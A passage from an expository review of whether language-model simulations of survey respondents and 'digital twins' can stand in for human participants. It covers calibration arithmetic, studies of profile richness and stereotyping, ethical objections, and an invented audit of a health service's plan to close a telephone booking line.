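H is the human respondents' average answer, S_same is the model's average for those same people, and S_all is its average for a much larger simulated sample of the same population. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the simulation can change the human result.

Suppose that 62 percent of a random sample of 400 people favour a law. The model predicts 69 percent for the same 400 people and 70 percent for 10,000 simulated members of the population. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 62 − (69 − 70), or 63 percent. The model overstates support by about 7 points, but this error cancels because it affects both simulated averages. The remaining 1-point difference between those averages is a sign that the 400 people include slightly too few likely supporters.

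The corrected estimate isn't always more precise than the human answers alone. Suppose the model predicts 75 percent of the 400 people correctly. The standard error is 2.4 points for the human answers alone and 2.5 for the corrected estimate, because the model's individual errors add noise. The best weight for the model's predictions in this example is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 62.5 percent with a standard error of 2.2 points, as precise as surveying 500 people.

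Adding a very large, optimally weighted simulated sample to a survey of n people gives the same precision as surveying n/(1 − r²) people without the simulation, where r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.20, so adding them to a survey of 400 people would give the precision of surveying only about 417.

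Real gains have been modest too. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones was worth at most 1,275 more human decisions. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14 percent. Such gains can still be worth paying for. Lam and colleagues paid about a cent for each set of answers. At that price, 100,000 predictions would cost about $1,000, which is less than the cost of surveying another 1,275 people at anything above 80 cents per person.

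But calibration needs human answers for every new question and every group, so for groups that surveys barely reach, it is as hard as an audit. It can help researchers get more out of a survey, but it can't replace one. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* likewise calls replacing participants with a model unreliable, and mainly studies other ways to use a model's predictions.

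### The case for using simulations now

Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic. They identify five problems: lack of diversity, bias, sycophancy, reasoning unlike a person's, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They consider all five tractable and note that most studies have used only a small fraction of the methods that could improve accuracy. They already accept simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, because finding interesting possibilities can matter more in such studies than avoiding false alarms.

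The results on predicting experiments are the best support for this view. Anthis and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 91 percent in the working paper, and members of the public 84 percent, on a correlation adjusted for measurement error. Bickley adds that in the published study, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than either alone. Anthis and colleagues note that the working paper didn't report how well GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict. Researchers would most need its help with those effects.

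Predicting an experiment's effect is also easier in one respect than predicting opinions. The effect is the difference in responses between people who saw a message and people who didn't, so an error that is the same in both groups cancels out. Predicting effects accurately is therefore weak evidence that a model can estimate how many people hold an opinion.

Even for experiments, the predicted effect sizes were unreliable. Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who used such a prediction to plan for 400 participants would need about 1,600.

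A simulation can also be a poor filter if it only labels ideas as effective or ineffective. In the repeated psychology and management experiments, models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose 10 of 100 new ideas work. At these rates, about 8 of those 10 and 75 of the other 90 would pass, so about 10 percent of the passing ideas would work, the same share as before filtering. Both rates are the highest for any model tested and may come from different models, so other filters could do better. Ranking ideas by predicted effect makes better use of what models do well, provided researchers then test the top ones on people.

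### Whether richer profiles cure stereotyping

Defenders of simulation often blame stereotyped answers on sparse profiles. If a profile lists only someone's age, sex and party, the model has little to base its answers on except what is typical of such people. Researchers can test this explanation with digital twins.

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with members of the panel of over 2,000 people whose twins were described earlier. They had GPT-4.1 answer as each person and compared its answers with the person's own on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article. In the table, an accuracy of 100 would mean no error, and the correlation measures how well the model distinguished people who gave higher answers from those who gave lower ones.

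| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 62.9 | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6 | 0.15 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 74.8 | 0.20 |

The full record improved the correlation, but its advantage in accuracy over demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance. A model can rank people correctly and still miss their answers, so correlation can improve when accuracy does not. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. With demographic facts, the model answers 3 for both. With the full record, it answers 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, so the accuracy is the same, but only the full record gets the order right.

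A correlation of 0.20 is low, though the twins achieved it without any human answers to the new questions. A conventional statistical model given the same records needed about 180 people's answers to each question to match that. Even with 650, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins relied on stereotypes, partly because the twins' answers were closer to those of demographic simulations than to those of the real people (average differences of 13 and 25 percent of the scale). This comparison is biased against the twins because people's own answers vary from day to day. Suppose someone's answer varies between 2 and 6, with an average of 4. Two simulations that both answer 4 agree perfectly, but can be two points from the person's answer on a given day, even if neither uses a stereotype.

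Park and colleagues obtained better results with the 1,052 Americans behind the interview-based twins described earlier, who had also answered several surveys. They had Claude Opus 5.5 predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, leaving that person's answers to the questions being predicted out of the prompt. With demographic facts alone, it was right 60.4 percent of the time, about the same as always guessing the most common answer (59.3 percent). With the interview and surveys, it was right 72.8 percent of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time two weeks later, so using the interview and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency.

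The researchers also tested whether each simulation agreed more with the person or with a prediction from age, gender, race, ideology and party. For simulations built from a short paragraph people wrote about themselves, agreement was 15.6 percentage points higher with the demographic prediction than with the person. For those built from the interview and surveys, it was 3.6 points higher with the person. Day-to-day variation in people's answers lowers agreement with the person in this test too, which makes the reversal more convincing.

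The two studies' results probably differ because Park and colleagues' profiles matched the questions more closely. Park and colleagues predicted survey answers from other answers to the same survey. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about topics that the earlier records seldom covered. Park and colleagues saw a similar failure in games played for real money, where the richer profiles predicted participants' behavior no more accurately than demographic facts did.

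Richer profiles can therefore reduce stereotyping if they contain facts close to the question, but they don't fix the other faults. In Park and colleagues' study, the average correlation between two survey answers was still 0.21 instead of 0.12, and simulated experimental effects were 4.9 times too large in the median experiment. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after collecting the data but before revising the study. A fourth holds equity in the company.

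The twins that Peng and colleagues tested also had systematic biases, such as accepting hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they represented. A company that sells hiring software could therefore get misleadingly favorable results from such twins, even if their profiles were detailed.

Rich profiles also remove much of the saving from simulation. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, or about $63,000 in total. That expense can be worthwhile for a panel that will answer many questions on related topics. But simulating a small group this way still requires finding its members and persuading them to talk for two hours.

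### Speaking for the group

Some critics would object to using a model in place of a group even if it reproduced the group's answers exactly. Anthis and colleagues quote a 2024 review in which Agnew and colleagues concluded that proposals to simulate participants conflict with the "foundational values of work with human participants". Bickley notes that simulated respondents have no lived experience, local knowledge or real stake in the issue.

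The objection has force because a survey informs the organisation that pays for it and also lets the people interviewed refuse to take part, complain about a question or raise a problem that nobody had asked about. A perfect forecast of an election would not entitle anyone to cancel the vote. Similarly, a council that replaced a consultation with an accurate simulation would know what residents thought but would have taken away their chance to say it. Making the simulation more accurate would not resolve this objection, which depends on whether the group had a claim to be heard.

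Piloting a questionnaire on simulated respondents is easy to defend when the pilot changes only confusing wording, because real people still answer the final questionnaire, which is clearer as a result. But pilots also determine which topics and proposals reach real people, who may never see an idea that did poorly with simulated respondents. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking a few members of the group being simulated what the questionnaire should cover before they run any simulations.

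Another reply is that simulation can spare people distressing material. Peng and colleagues mention that language models can simulate potentially harmful scenarios without ethical risk. For example, a researcher preparing a survey for assault survivors could test early drafts on simulated respondents, so that fewer survivors would have to read upsetting and badly written questions.

However, models tend to be least reliable on such subjects. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations where people feel pressure to give a socially acceptable answer, and the repeated experiments on race and gender had a low success rate. Many survivors may also prefer to be asked, and deciding for them that the subject is too painful also speaks for them. The argument supports using a simulation to catch unclear wording before a few survivors, who know what the material contains and have agreed to read it,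 review it, but not reporting simulated answers as survivors' views.

Digital twins also raise the question of whether the person has agreed to be copied. The participants in Park and colleagues' study consented only to academic use, so the researchers can't use the interviews or the twins commercially.

### An invented audit

A regional health service has introduced online appointment booking and wants to know how patients aged 70 and over will respond. It is considering simulating them for two purposes. The first is to choose which 6 of 12 draft leaflets about online booking to test with real patients. The second is to estimate what share of older patients who live alone would be unable to book online. If the share is below 10 percent, the service plans to close its telephone booking line.

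The service has unpublished data from after the model's training ended. In two earlier trials, older patients tested 12 leaflets about other online services. A recent random-sample survey covered 1,200 patients aged 70 and over, 400 of whom live alone. The auditors list all its questions about technology and access to care, draw 20 at random, and set these pass marks before running the simulation:

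| Purpose | Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing leaflets | Patients' three best leaflets in the simulated top six | All three in both trials | Passed: three and three |
| Choosing leaflets | Comparison with a baseline, the staff's own top six | More than the staff found | Passed: staff found two and two |
| Choosing leaflets | Top six after reordering the facts in the persona prompts | At least five unchanged | Passed: five |
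| Closing the line | Average error for patients living alone | At most 5 points | Failed: 9 points |
| Closing the line | Gap between those living alone and others | 0.5 to 1.5 times the real gap | Failed: 0.4 times |
| Closing the line | Questions with a missing answer that at least 5 percent of people gave | None | Failed: 6 of 20 |
| Closing the line | Share who have internet access but need help to use it | Within 5 points | Failed: 1 percent instead of 14 |

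The leaflet results are unlikely to be luck. A random choice of six leaflets would include the best three one time in 11, and would do so in both trials less than 1 percent of the time. The new leaflets also resemble the audited ones in subject, purpose and audience. A mistake would have fairly small consequences, because real patients will still test the shortlist.

The auditors therefore permit this use for one year, with the same version of the model and only for leaflets about online services. They also require the service to add two of the six rejected leaflets, chosen at random, to the test with patients. If either is among the best, the service must stop using the simulation and repeat the audit. Without this condition, nobody would find out if the simulation was discarding good leaflets.

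For the telephone line, the simulation estimates that 6 percent of older patients living alone would be unable to book online. This is below the 10 percent limit, but with an average error of 9 points, the real share could easily be above it. Sampling error in the survey explains little of that error. With 400 respondents and a design effect of 1.5, a perfect model would appear to be off by about 2.4 points on average on evenly divided questions. The model also almost entirely missed people who have internet access but need help to use it, and they are among the most likely to need the telephone.

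The auditors reject this use. Even if the model had passed, they would have had another reason to consult patients, because closing the line would affect people who had no say and might find it hard to complain. They recommend putting the question to 400 older patients who live alone, and closing the line only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval is below 10 percent. With the same design effect, a result of 6 percent would meet this condition, because its interval would be about 3 to 9 percent. A result of 8 percent would not, because its interval would reach about 11 percent. The service must conduct the survey by post or telephone, because an online questionnaire would miss many of the people who can't book online.
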